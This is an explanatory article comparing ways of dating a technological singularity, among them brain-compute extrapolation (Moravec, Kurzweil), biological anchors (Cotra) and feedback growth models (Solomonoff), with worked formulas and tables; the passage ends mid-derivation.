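# Methods of projecting a technological singularity compared: trend extrapolation, logistic fits and qualitative extrapolation

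## What a singularity projection consists of

A technological singularity is a projected break in history caused by technology. In the best-known version, machines surpass human intelligence and improve themselves, and events then move too fast for people to foresee or control. Other versions concern the whole economy or the pace of invention and do not require intelligent machines. The word goes back to a remark by the mathematician John von Neumann, which Stanislaw Ulam reported in 1958. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, established it as a term in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993).

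A singularity projection gives a date or span of years for a technological singularity by extending a past pattern forward. Authors have made such projections since the 1960s, using patterns as different as the price of computer chips and the history of life. Their dates disagree partly because they use different data and curves, and partly because they do not all date the same event.

### Which event the date refers to

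Sandberg (2010), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, collected nine meanings of the term. Five need only a line here:

- self-improving technology, in which better tools speed up the making of still better ones;
- the emergence of superintelligence, whatever its cause;
- a phase transition to a new form of organisation, for instance one in which machines succeed humanity;
- a complexity disaster, in which growing interconnection raises payoffs and instability together until a crisis comes;
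- infinite progress, a rate of progress that becomes infinite at a finite date. Sandberg doubted that anyone much believes in it.

The other four are accelerating change, intelligence explosion, prediction horizon and inflection point, and they matter most for the projections that carry a date.

Accelerating change is exponential or faster growth of technology, with economic and social change following. Sandberg names the inventor Ray Kurzweil among its proponents. The projected date is when technology passes a level that the author considers decisive. Growth continues along the same curve afterwards, and no particular event has to happen on that date.

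An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which machines help to build better machines. The British mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine better than any human at all such activities could design an even better machine. Forethought's more recent *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes three loops by what AI must improve: software alone, software and chip technology, or software, chip technology and chip production.

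Vinge used "singularity" to mean a prediction horizon. He wrote that once greater-than-human intelligence drives events, "our models must be discarded". A limit to foresight can't be plotted on a graph, so an author who wants to date it has to date its cause. Vinge therefore projected when superhuman intelligence would arrive.

"Singularity" can mean the inflection point in the middle of an S-shaped curve, when growth is fastest and begins to slow. Sandberg attributes this meaning to the physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis and to the FAQ of the Extropians, a futurist movement. An author who uses the word this way expects change to slow after that date, whereas Kurzweil expects it to keep speeding up, so two projections can give the same year but disagree about what follows.

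Mixing the meanings can also make a projection contradict itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), observed that accelerating change, the prediction horizon and the intelligence explosion support one another in their mild forms but contradict one another in their strong ones. This limits trend extrapolation, which can support a projection up to the event it dates but hardly beyond it. An example is extending Moore's law, the rule of thumb that computing capacity doubles about every 18 months, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to describe the year 2099. Under the strong prediction horizon, nobody could describe that world, and under the strong intelligence explosion, progress would long since have become faster than the old doubling time.

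Yudkowsky criticized defining the singularity as an inflection point because he saw no argument for why the moment of fastest change should matter. The objection to its importance is fair, but the inflection point is still adequate for dating a singularity, since a logistic curve has exactly one.

Sandberg also argued that historical data can reveal only a process that is already under way, so they probably cannot support or refute an intelligence explosion or a prediction horizon.

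### The four parts

A singularity projection has four parts, whatever event its author means by "singularity": a quantity, a data series for that quantity, a curve or pattern that extends the series, and a rule for getting a date from the extended series.

Nobody can measure technology directly, so forecasters choose a countable proxy: calculations per dollar, population, output, innovations, or the gaps between great events. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), David Roodman chose gross world product, the total output of the world economy, over population because he thought output was a better indicator of the capacity to innovate. The data points in such series can be unevenly spaced. In Roodman's, the two earliest estimates are 5,000 years apart and the two latest are nine years apart, so a few conjectural points represent most of the period.

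The role of the author's judgement is clearest in the choice of curve, because several formulas usually fit the same points closely. Some authors use no formula and work from a verbal pattern, for example that each era was shorter than the one before.

A hyperbola has a built-in date, the moment at which the formula becomes infinite, and a logistic curve has its midpoint. An exponential curve has no such point, so anyone who projects with one must bring in a threshold from outside, such as an estimate of the computing power of the human brain. Any error in the threshold causes an error in the projected date.

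### The growth laws

In the formulas below, X is the quantity at time t, X′ is its rate of change, X₀ is its starting value, and g and r are constants.

Exponential growth is growth in proportion to size:

X′ = gX, with the solution X = X₀e^(gt).

Exponential growth has a constant percentage rate and therefore a constant doubling time. A bank account that earns 1% a year doubles in about 70 years, whether it holds ten dollars or ten million, and its balance is finite at every date.

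In doubly exponential growth the percentage rate rises too, but only with the logarithm of the quantity. For a quantity that starts at 1,

X′ = g(1 + ln X)X, with the solution X = exp(e^(gt) − 1).

This curve climbs enormously fast and still never reaches infinity.

In hyperbolic growth the percentage rate rises in step with the quantity itself, so that a doubled quantity grows at double the rate:

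X′ = gX², with the solution X = X₀/(1 − gX₀t).

The denominator falls to zero at t = 1/(gX₀), and there the formula becomes infinite. That date is the finite-time singularity.

Logistic growth has a ceiling, K:

X′ = r(K − X)X, with the solution X = K/(1 + (K/X₀ − 1)e^(−rKt)).

While X is small, the curve is nearly exponential. Growth is fastest at the inflection point, X = K/2, and then slows as X approaches K. Sandberg expects exponential growth in resource use to end because even a civilisation spreading at the speed of light would reach a volume that grows only with the cube of time, and exponential growth eventually exceeds cubic growth. He finds a limit on knowledge less obvious, though the number of discoverable facts may be finite.

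To see how the laws diverge, suppose that each quantity starts at 1 and initially grows at a continuously compounded rate of 10% a year, and that the logistic curve has a ceiling of 10.

| Growth law | Year 5 | Year 9 | Year 20 | Year 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, ceiling 10 | 1.62 | 2.32 | 5.06 | 7.57 |
| Exponential | 1.65 | 2.46 | 7.39 | 20.1 |
| Doubly exponential | 1.91 | 4.30 | 595 | about 194 million |
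| Hyperbolic | 2.00 | 10 | infinite in year 10 | – |

After one year, all four curves stand between 1.10 and 1.11. After nine, the logistic curve is only 6% below the exponential, a gap that errors in historical data can easily hide, while the hyperbola has reached 10 and becomes infinite a year later. The hyperbola's first doubling takes 5 years, the next 2.5 and the next 1.25, so infinitely many doublings fit into 10 years. The doubly exponential curve's doublings also shorten, from 5.3 years to 3.4 to 2.6, but not fast enough for infinitely many to fit into a finite time. The exponential doubles every 6.9 years. The logistic curve passes its inflection point shortly before year 20.

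With the same numbers, a threshold ten times higher postpones the date by 23 years on the exponential, while going from 10 to 100 on the hyperbola takes less than one year. The choice of threshold therefore hardly matters on the hyperbola, and the projected date depends almost entirely on whether the curve really is one.

Whether a projection has a singularity, and when, also depends on which growth equation the author picks. The general form is X′ = gX^φ, where φ = 1 gives the exponential and φ = 2 the hyperbola of the example. Any φ above 1 produces a finite-time singularity, at t = 1/(g(φ − 1)) for a quantity that starts at 1. If growth starts at 10% a year, the singularity comes in year 10 with an exponent of 2, year 20 with 1.5 and year 100 with 1.1. Doubly exponential growth has no finite-time singularity, but a small change to its equation can also produce one. If the factor (1 + ln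 X) becomes (1 + (ln X)²), the curve reaches infinity before year 16.

Kurzweil works through several of these equations in the appendix to *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) and settles on doubly exponential growth. He says that the trends to date match it. He also gives a reason unrelated to the fit, which is that he finds infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world of finite matter and energy.

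The logistic equation normally levels off at a fixed ceiling, but it can produce hyperbolic growth if the population's growth raises that ceiling fast enough. *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (Johansen and Sornette, 2001) derives this result by assuming that a larger population invents more, and that its inventions raise the number of people the Earth can feed more than in proportion to the population. The ceiling then rises faster than the population approaches it, so the term that slows growth becomes negligible, leaving a power law with an exponent above 1.

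### When a formula becomes infinite

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a formula stops yielding a usable value. No population or economy will ever be infinite, and people who fit hyperbolas know this. Johansen and Sornette treat such points as idealisations that "foreshadow an important transition or change of regime". The quantity itself does not have to become infinite. In one of their examples, X = e^(tX), X rises only from 1 to about 2.72, but its growth rate becomes infinite.

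Sandberg compares the singularity in a growth formula to those in Newton's and Einstein's equations for gravity, which physicists take as signs of where those theories stop applying. Likewise, something the growth formula leaves out becomes important near the projected date. Roodman's example is the time people need to adopt an innovation. In a model that includes this delay, output can become enormous but stays finite.

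The economists Hendrik Hakenes and Andreas Irmen, whose work Sandberg discusses, call a description of knowledge growth plausible only if knowledge never becomes infinite in finite time and never starts from zero at a finite date in the past. In the family X′ = gX^φ, only the exponential meets both conditions. Sandberg replies that a simple model doesn't need to hold for all time, and that its fit to the past and present should count for more than its failure at the singularity. His argument is stronger, since an exponential also outgrows any finite planet and would fail the same standard a little later. But it supports the formula only as a description of the past, and makes it less reliable for predicting dates. A formula that must fail at its singularity may fail well before it. The projected date is then at most a deadline for some change of regime, and the formula doesn't show whether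 that change would be a leap, a levelling-off or a collapse.

In *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, a post for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, the computer scientist Ed Felten objects that a literal singularity requires growth faster than any exponential, and that virtually nothing in nature or society grows that way. Paul Christiano replied below the post that population growth had risen over the long run from 0.001% a year to 1%. So Felten's premise is too strong, but he is right that machine intelligence will not become infinite, and few authors claim that it will. Vinge explained in his *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005* that he had borrowed the word from mathematics for a place where the rules profoundly change, and "not necessarily a place where anything becomes infinite".

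### The methods

Six methods recur in the literature. Some authors extrapolate computation per dollar until it matches an estimate of the brain's computation. Others assume that AI systems will do a growing share of AI research and calculate how much this speeds up progress. Demographers, physicists and economists have fitted hyperbolas to world population or economic output and taken the date at which the curve becomes infinite as the projected date. A logistic curve fitted to counts of innovations gives an inflection point instead. Other authors compile major milestones in cosmic, biological and human history, measure how the intervals between them shrink, and project when the intervals would reach zero. Others argue by analogy, using what past transitions such as the adoption of farming and industry had in common to infer the timing or character of the next.

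## Extrapolating computer capacity to the level of the brain

In 1970, I. J. Good made an early attempt to predict when machines would match human intelligence by comparing computers with the brain. He expected human-level AI in 1993, give or take a decade, based partly on the number of neurons in the brain and the price of electronic components, according to the *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI* by AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, and Ray Kurzweil later developed the idea in detail.

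The forecaster first collects data on price-performance, the amount of computation that a fixed sum of money buys. The forecaster then estimates brain-equivalent computation, the number of operations per second needed to match a human brain. Extending the price-performance trend to this estimate gives a projected date when the fixed sum will buy brain-equivalent hardware. Finally, the forecaster has to assume how soon intelligent software will follow.

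The date of the crossing is simple arithmetic. If $1,000 buys P operations per second today, the brain needs B, and price-performance doubles every D years, then

years until the crossing = D × log₂(B/P),

where log₂(B/P) is the number of doublings still missing. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, Moravec estimated that the personal computers of 1999 were a million times too weak, which is 20 doublings. If price-performance doubled every year, as it roughly had in the 1990s, they would catch up in 2019. With a doubling every 18 months they would need until 2029, and with one every 30 months until 2049. Moravec himself allowed two or three decades.

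### The growth of price-performance

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) plotted computing power per $1,000 for 150 machines built between 1900 and 1997. Computing power per $1,000 rose a thousandfold from 1900 to 1940, doubling every four years, and a millionfold from 1940 to 1980, doubling every two years. He put the doubling time at 18 months for the 1980s and 12 months for the late 1990s. Kurzweil found a similar pattern with 49 machines. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he gave a doubling time of three years for 1910 to 1950, two years for 1950 to 1966, and one year at the time of writing.

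Both men gave reasons to expect growth to continue. Kurzweil conceded that any single technology follows an S-curve, and he expected Moore's law to end by 2019. But computing had already moved from electromechanical calculators to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and then integrated circuits, and growth had continued each time. He expected three-dimensional circuits to come next. Moravec pointed out that engineers had already predicted the end in the mid-1970s, when the details on chips were about three micrometres wide, and that progress had then sped up. These precedents are a fair reason to distrust predictions that growth is about to stop, but a weaker reason to expect a particular doubling time, because growth could continue through another change of technology at a slower rate.

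Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-Term Trends in Information Technology*, tested whether growth had been faster than exponential. They examined six long data series on the storage, transmission and processing of information, five of which reach back to the nineteenth century. In all six, they could reject a constant doubling time but not a shortening one. The result supports the upward bend in Moravec's and Kurzweil's charts as a description of the past, but it doesn't show that the bend continues. A single exponential would also fit the whole century badly if the doubling time had fallen from three years to 18 months and then stayed there.

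Later figures suggest that the doubling time stopped shortening. Kurzweil's *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024) reports that a dollar, adjusted for inflation, bought about 11,200 times as much computing power as when his 2005 book came out. That is 13.5 doublings in about 18 years, or one every 16 months, which matches the rate he states and is slower than the one-year doubling he reported in 2001. His doubly exponential curve from 2001 implied growth of about 220,000-fold over the same period, roughly twenty times what he measured. He describes his new chart as a roughly straight line on a logarithmic scale, which means ordinary exponential growth.

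Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu of the research institute Epoch AI found a still slower rate in *Trends in GPU Price-Performance* (2022). They studied 470 graphics processors (the chips on which most AI systems run) released between 2006 and 2021. Operations per second per dollar doubled about every 2.5 years, and about every 2.1 years for the processors that machine-learning researchers used most. Part of the gap probably arises because Kurzweil plots the best price-performance available at each date. His series therefore includes gains from switching to more specialised kinds of machine, which a series confined to graphics processors leaves out.

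### Moravec's estimate from the retina

Moravec started from the retina because scientists understood it better than most other nerve tissue and because engineers had written programs that did similar work. The human retina sends signals to the brain along about a million fibres. Each reports an edge or a movement in its own small patch of the image, about ten times a second. A computer-vision program needed around 100 instructions for one such detection, which gives

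1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 times a second = 10⁹ instructions per second.

The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina, so Moravec multiplied his estimate for the retina by 100,000 and got 10¹⁴, or 100 trillion, instructions per second. This figure is for efficient programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons do together. It allows only 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron, which he thought was probably too few to simulate an individual neuron.

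The multiplication assumes that a cubic centimetre of brain does as much useful computation as a cubic centimetre of retina. Moravec defended this in *Ripples and Puddles* on the ground that neurons throughout the brain seem to work about as hard as those in the visual system. Elsewhere he called it "a risky extrapolation that must serve until something better emerges". In his book *Mind Children* (1988) he had scaled by the number of neurons and reached 10¹³, a figure he repeated in *The Universal Robot*. He explained in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004) that he switched to volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. Scaling by the neuron counts in his 1998 article, 100 million for the retina and 100 billion for the brain, would yield 10¹², a hundredth of that article's estimate.

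Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's capacity, 10¹⁴ instructions per second, in two ways. The first used the chess computer Deep Blue, which examined 200 million positions a second when it beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. A general-purpose computer would need about 16,000 instructions per position, so Deep Blue's chess performance was equivalent to about 3 × 10¹² instructions per second, a thirtieth of the estimate for the brain. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. This supports the estimate only weakly, since nobody had measured that fraction and one three-hundredth might have seemed just as plausible. The second check used memory. If each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses stores one byte, the brain holds 100 million megabytes. Computers have usually had about one megabyte of memory for every million instructions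 per second, and applying that ratio to the brain again gives 10¹⁴. This check assumes that one byte per synapse is right and that brains share a ratio computer buyers chose for convenience.

Moravec based his date on when a computer with the capacity of a brain would cost about $1,000. The largest supercomputers of 1998 were already within a factor of a hundred of his estimate of that capacity, but he thought nobody would spend tens of millions of dollars on a machine to do what any human can do. *Mind Children* had projected that a $10 million supercomputer would have enough power for a humanlike machine before 2010, and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030. In 1998 he projected that home computers would have the capacity of a brain before 2030.

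So the date hardly moved, although his estimate of the brain's computing capacity had grown tenfold. He recalled in 2004 that newer data had shown computing costs falling faster than before, which happened to offset the larger requirement. The agreement between the two projections therefore doesn't independently confirm the date.

Moravec's projected dates depended on the budget he assumed. He gave his earliest date in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978), where he concluded that engineers could close the millionfold gap in ten years. He later explained that he had been thinking of an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme, with a million chips wired together for a few billion dollars. Nobody funded it, so he based later projections on supercomputers and finally on home computers.

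The 1998 projection looks reasonable as a forecast of hardware. Nvidia's RTX 4090 graphics card went on sale in 2022 for $1,599 and performs about 83 trillion standard 32-bit operations per second. That is roughly half of Moravec's figure of 10¹⁴ per $1,000. Neural networks can also use less precise arithmetic, which the card performs several times faster.

### Kurzweil's estimate from connections

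Kurzweil counted the connections between neurons instead of scaling up from one organ. In his 2001 essay he assumed 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second in each connection:

10¹¹ × 10³ × 200 = 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second.

Kurzweil's figure for one brain, which he called conservatively high, is 200 times Moravec's. Kurzweil multiplied it by ten billion people to get 2 × 10²⁶ for the whole human race.

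| Projection | One brain, operations per second | $1,000 buys one brain | $1,000 buys all human brains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, *Mind Children*, 1988 | 10¹³ | by 2030 | – |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10¹⁴ | before 2030 | – |
| Kurzweil, 2001 | 2 × 10¹⁶ | around 2023 | around 2049 |
| Kurzweil, 2008 | 2 × 10¹⁶ | around 2020 | by 2055 |

The last row comes from Kurzweil's *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine* (Scientific American, 2008). His dates vary a little even within one text. The 2001 essay gives 2023 in its list of results and, a few paragraphs later, "around 2020" for personal computers, in line with his earlier predictions.

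His dates are no later than Moravec's, despite his much larger requirement, because he expected faster growth. He also changed the unit from 2000 onward, counting the simpler calculations of a neural network, which he took to be at least 100 times cheaper than those of an ordinary processor. He estimated that a factor of 100 shifts the date by about six years.

Kurzweil predicted that human-level intelligence would come later than hardware with the brain's capacity, which leaves time to develop the software. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) he predicted that by 2029 a machine would pass the Turing test, in which judges exchange text messages with a machine and a person and try to tell which is which. He repeated that date in 2005 and 2024.

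### The calculation behind 2045

Kurzweil's best-known date is later still. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) he placed the singularity around 2045, and AI Impacts (2015), in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, reconstructed the calculation from the book:

1. In the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy about 10¹⁷ calculations per second.
2. By then the world will spend about $10¹² a year on computation, a billion times as much. Each year's new hardware will therefore provide at least 10²⁶ calculations per second. Kurzweil's range extends to 10²⁹.
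3. All living human brains together also perform about 10²⁶, so each year's production will equal the whole of humanity.
4. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy 10²⁶. With the same spending, a year's production will come to 10³⁵, a billion times all human brains.

Kurzweil dated the singularity to the fourth step because he thought the events of the early 2030s would not yet expand human intelligence profoundly enough. AI Impacts found it unclear why a billion should be the right multiple. The choice affects the date, since the same calculation would give the early 2030s if matching humanity once were enough, and a date between then and Kurzweil's for a multiple of a thousand. AI Impacts also noted that Kurzweil compares humanity with the hardware produced in one year, although his conclusion depends on all the hardware in use. This is a smaller problem, since computers last only a few years.

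The required growth rate is a more serious difficulty. To go from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁶ in 12 to 15 years, price-performance must double every five to six months. The top of Kurzweil's range in the second step corresponds to 10²⁰ for $1,000 in the early 2030s, which would require a doubling every seven to nine months. Kurzweil measured a doubling time of 16 months for the period since 2005. At that rate, growth from 10¹⁷ in 2032 reaches 10²⁶ around 2072. At the graphics processors' doubling time of 30 months, it does so around 2107. Starting from 10²⁰ instead, the dates are 2059 and 2082.

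Kurzweil has long expected faster growth than this. In an oral history for the Computer History Museum (2013), he said that computers would be a billion times more powerful in 25 years, which requires a doubling every ten months. In 2024 he wrote that the world was still on schedule for 2045, but he described the event as people connecting their brains to computers and extending their minds "many millions-fold". The 2005 calculation used a different threshold, a yearly production of computing capacity a billion times greater than that of all human brains, so the unchanged date doesn't mean that the calculation still works.

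### How far an error moves the date

Kurzweil argued that an error of several orders of magnitude in the brain estimate would shift his dates by only a few years. In the formula for the crossing, a tenfold error in B adds or removes 3.3 doublings, which take 5 years at 18 months per doubling and about 8 years at 30 months. Moravec's and Kurzweil's estimates differ by a factor of 200, or 7.6 doublings, which take 11 years at the faster rate and 19 at the slower.

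An error in the doubling time is multiplied by the number of doublings still needed. In Moravec's comparison for 1999, the gap is 20 doublings, so lengthening the doubling time from 18 to 30 months adds 20 years to the time computers need to reach the brain's capacity. With three doublings left, the same change adds three years. The growth rate therefore matters more than the estimate of the brain's capacity in a long-range projection, but the brain estimate becomes relatively more important as the gap narrows.

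Joseph Carlsmith's report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), compares four ways of estimating the brain's computing capacity. The first adds up the signalling in neurons and synapses. The second, like Moravec's, scales up from a part of the brain whose function engineers can reproduce. The other two seek upper limits based on the brain's energy use and on the rate at which its parts can communicate. Many of the estimates he discussed fall between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ operations per second. Carlsmith considered it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ would be enough, given the right software, and gave a less than 10% chance that more than 10²¹ would be needed.

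That range contains both Moravec's and Kurzweil's figures. Its ends are 13.3 doublings apart, which is 20 years with a doubling time of 18 months and 33 years with one of 30 months. Kurzweil's remark about a few years holds for a difference of one order of magnitude, but careful estimates still differ by up to four.

### From running a brain to training one

A machine with the brain's capacity still has to acquire its abilities. Modern AI systems do this in training, when a program adjusts the numerical settings of a neural network over an enormous number of examples. Training takes far more computation than even a year of use. In *Forecasting Transformative AI with Biological Anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra, also of Open Philanthropy, based her projection on the computation needed for training. She defined transformative AI as AI with an effect comparable to the Industrial Revolution's.

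Cotra's anchors are biological quantities that might indicate how much computation the training would need. The simplest is the computation a human brain performs in its first billion seconds, or 32 years, which is about 10²⁴ operations at a rate of 10¹⁵ per second. The largest is all the computation that nervous systems performed during evolution, about 10⁴¹ operations. The other anchors fall between these two. Some are based on the number of examples that a neural network of about the brain's capacity would have to learn from, and another is based on the amount of information in the human genome.

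She weighted each anchor and combined the result with forecasts of hardware prices, algorithmic improvements, and how much a developer would be willing to pay for one training run. Her median date for transformative AI was around 2050. This method clearly improves on the older one because it quantifies the step that Moravec and Kurzweil had left to a general expectation about software, and it gives a probability for each year. However, the anchors alone do little to narrow the date, because they span 17 orders of magnitude, or 56 doublings. At 30 months per doubling, covering that range would take 141 years if falling hardware prices were the only source of progress. The median therefore depends heavily on the weights and on the forecasts of spending and algorithms.

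Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the approach altogether in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works* (2021). He argued that AI systems use computation so differently from brains or evolution that the biological quantities are useless for estimating what AI needs. He saw Moravec's projections as an earlier form of the same mistake. His objection is strong against any single anchor but weaker against using a wide range to express ignorance, which is closer to what Cotra did.

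In 2022 Cotra moved her median to about 2040. Her reasons included a lower bar for what counts as transformative and developers' continued progress with larger models. Developers have also passed the smallest anchor, the lifetime anchor. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, the language model it released in 2023. That is about twenty times the lifetime figure, but GPT-4 did not have an effect like that of the Industrial Revolution. Cotra had given the lifetime anchor only a small weight, so this doesn't refute her model, but it is evidence against the idea that a machine becomes humanlike once its training uses as much computation as a human lifetime.

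### Capacity and ability

The main objection to all these projections is that a computer with the brain's capacity would not necessarily have its abilities. Ed Felten illustrated this with computer chess in a second post for Princeton CITP. The standard measure of a player's strength is the Elo rating, and a player rated 100 points above another should score 64% against them. The ratings of the best programs rose in an almost straight line for more than 30 years, while computing power and the efficiency of the algorithms grew exponentially. Felten concluded that exponential improvement in what goes into an AI system may bring only linear improvement in what it can do. He saw the same diminishing returns in medicine, where each doubling of computing power improves health a little.

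Moravec had used the history of chess for the opposite purpose. By his account, chess programs rose from a rating of 800 in 1956 to over 2700 in 1997, helped by good ideas, stored openings and a ten-million-fold increase in the number of positions they could examine. If speed accounted for the whole gain, each doubling added about 80 points. This is the linear relation that Felten describes, and machines still surpassed the world champion. A rising straight line eventually crosses any fixed level, so diminishing returns do not prevent machines from reaching human ability, but they do make an explosion in ability after that point much less likely.

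Whether the returns diminish also depends on the scale. Elo is logarithmic, with every 100 points multiplying the odds of beating a fixed opponent by about 1.8, so a linear rise in Elo is exponential growth in those odds. Felten calls Elo the natural measure of skill, and it is the usual one, but most other abilities have no agreed scale. Whether progress in them looks linear or exponential therefore depends as much on the measure as on the machine.

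A second form of the objection concerns software. Kurzweil accepted that hardware is necessary but not sufficient. He expected the missing knowledge to come from reverse engineering the brain, and argued in support that the resolution of brain scanning and the size of the databases were both doubling every year. Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and Mark Greaves replied in *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011) that understanding does not grow in this way. They argued that the more scientists learn about a system as complex as the brain, the harder further progress becomes, and they called this effect the complexity brake. Allen and Greaves have the stronger argument, because a database can double in size without anyone understanding the brain twice as well. AI Impacts observed that settling the question would require better measures of progress in neuroscience.

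Some forecasters have estimated the delay between sufficient hardware and human-level AI. In 1988 David Waltz expected hardware to reach human capacity in 2017 and thought that human-level AI might take another twenty years. In 2015 Richard Sutton, a pioneer of machine learning, gave a 50% chance that the software would follow within a decade of sufficient hardware, and arrived at a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2040. Such a delay can move the projected date more than a tenfold error in the estimate of the brain's capacity would, and estimates of the delay rest on much less data.

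Moravec argued that a lack of computing power had held AI software back. Between 1960 and 1990, he wrote, general computing power grew a hundred-thousandfold, but the power available to individual AI programs stayed at about one million instructions per second, as researchers went from having a few expensive computers to having many cheap ones of the same power. After 1990 the power per program doubled every year, and programs began to read print, recognise speech and drive vehicles across the country. In a reply to commentators published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, Moravec added that speed was not enough by itself, because human intuition also needs terabytes of accumulated knowledge.

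The history of neural networks supports Kurzweil's argument. Frank Rosenblatt, who built an early one, told Kurzweil in 1964 that networks with many layers might overcome the limits of his single-layer machine. According to Kurzweil, researchers largely ignored the approach until the mid-2010s, when enough computation and training examples became available. He calculates that the price-performance of computing had by then grown 2.8-billion-fold since 1969. Neural networks have since mastered Go, written essays and passed bar exams. Progress was sometimes abrupt. In October 2014 Tomaso Poggio, an AI researcher at MIT, estimated that machines were at least two decades away from describing the content of an image, and the following month Google presented a system that could do this.

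In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues measured how accurately language models learn to predict the next piece of a text. The models' error fell by roughly a tenth each time training computation increased tenfold. By this measure the returns diminish, as Felten would expect. Yet models with slightly lower error could do things that their predecessors could not, and the measured error does not directly indicate which abilities will appear or when.

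The objection that hardware would not help without an understanding of the brain is much weaker now, because developers obtained the software mainly by training large networks, with little of the brain scanning that Kurzweil had relied on. Their success also did not depend on $1,000 of hardware matching a brain, since the systems that changed expert opinion ran in data centres that cost far more. Kurzweil puts the capacity of a Google Cloud A3 system in 2023 at 2.6 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, about 1,300 times his estimate for a brain and 260,000 times Moravec's. If brain-equivalent computation were enough for human-level ability, systems of that size should already have had it.

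## Projecting AI progress that speeds itself up

Projections based on computer capacity assume that computing prices keep falling, at a rate AI does not affect, until hardware reaches a threshold. Other authors assume that machines take part in the research that improves them, as in Good's intelligence explosion. The projected date then depends mainly on the strength of this feedback, meaning how much an increase in research capacity speeds up progress.

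### Solomonoff's model of 1985

Ray Solomonoff, who worked on the mathematics of learning from data, put the idea into equations in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985). His model begins when machines match human problem-solving ability in fields such as mathematics and computer science. Let C be the size of the computer-science community, people and machines together, with the people alone counting as 1. Let x be the computing power that a dollar buys, also 1 at the start. R is the yearly spending on machine researchers, and R = 1 means that a year's spending at the starting price buys as much research capacity as all human computer scientists have. The number of people stays constant, so the community grows only by the machines that the money buys:

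C′ = Rx.

Solomonoff assumed that price-performance grows at a percentage rate proportional to the size of the community:

x′ = ACx.

With human researchers alone, he took price-performance to double every four years, so A = (ln 2)/4, or 0.1733. Dividing the equation for x by the equation for C gives

dx/dC = AC/R, and therefore x = 1 + A(C² − 1)/(2R).

Putting this into C′ = Rx leaves a single equation:

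C′ = A(C² − 1)/2 + R.

Once C is large, the squared term dominates, and the curve is nearly the hyperbola with an exponent of 2. It becomes infinite at a finite date for any positive R. Solomonoff gave the time to reach that date as 4.62 years for R = 1, 11.11 years for R = 0.1 and 21.51 years for R = 0.01, and Sandberg repeats these figures. Exact integration gives 4.52, 11.00 and 21.38 years, but an error of about a tenth of a year makes no difference to the forecast. Solomonoff probably calculated the curve in small steps, a method whose results lag slightly behind a curve that bends upward.

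To get a date, Solomonoff guessed that hardware with the power of a human brain cost $10 million in 1985. Ten thousand such machines, enough to match the computer-science community, would have cost $100 billion. At the rate of progress at the time, that price would fall a thousandfold in 40 years, to $100 million in 2025. Spending $10 million a year would then make R equal to 0.1, and the curve would become infinite around 2036. He did not expect literal infinity, so he used a hundredfold growth of the community as his threshold, which the equation places only six weeks earlier.

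Software could change Solomonoff's timeline a great deal. He thought a general theory of problem solving might take 1 to 50 years, and he expected human-level machines some years after that. His intervals add up to a date between the 2010s and the 2070s for machines with many times the capacity of the computer-science community.

If this model had no feedback, machines would enlarge the community but not speed up the improvement of computers. Price-performance would keep doubling every four years, and with R = 0.1 the community would be 4.3 times its original size after 11 years instead of infinite.

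Cases between these two need one more parameter. In Solomonoff's model, doubling the research community doubles the rate of progress. If the rate instead grows with C^λ, then λ measures the strength of the feedback, and Solomonoff's assumption is λ = 1. With R = 0.1 and everything else unchanged, the results are:

| Strength of feedback, λ | Effect of doubling the community on the rate of progress | Time until infinity |
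|---|---|---|
| 1 | +100% | 11 years |
| 0.5 | +41% | 18 years |
| 0.2 | +15% | 36 years |
| 0.1 | +7% | 66 years |
| 0 | none | never |

Weak feedback postpones the singularity by decades but doesn't remove it. Solomonoff leaned towards strong feedback, arguing in an afterthought to his article that a machine with n times the capacity would be much more than n times as productive, because its parts could share ideas far more completely than human colleagues can. It is also plausible that productivity would grow more slowly than capacity, since a larger community duplicates more work and has to wait for the same experiments.

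If improvements in computing become harder to find, the projection may no longer contain a singularity. Suppose the rate of progress is also divided by x^β to reflect this difficulty. The curve then reaches infinity in finite time only if λ is greater than β. If they are equal, growth is exponential, and if β is greater, growth is slower than exponential. Solomonoff's equations set β to zero. He acknowledged that their critical part was the assumption that the cost of computing would keep falling exponentially. That fall had depended on a series of new technologies, and for those not yet discovered he could offer only "a faith based on performance of the past".

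### Which assumption makes the curve infinite

Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, used the world's stock of knowledge, W, and the speed of computers, V. He began by assuming that each added unit of knowledge multiplies computer speed by the same factor:

V = e^W.

If people add knowledge at a steady rate, W′ = 1 and V = e^t, which is ordinary exponential growth. If computers also add knowledge in proportion to their speed,

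W′ = 1 + V, with the solution V = 1/(e^(−t) − 1),

and speed becomes infinite at t = 0.

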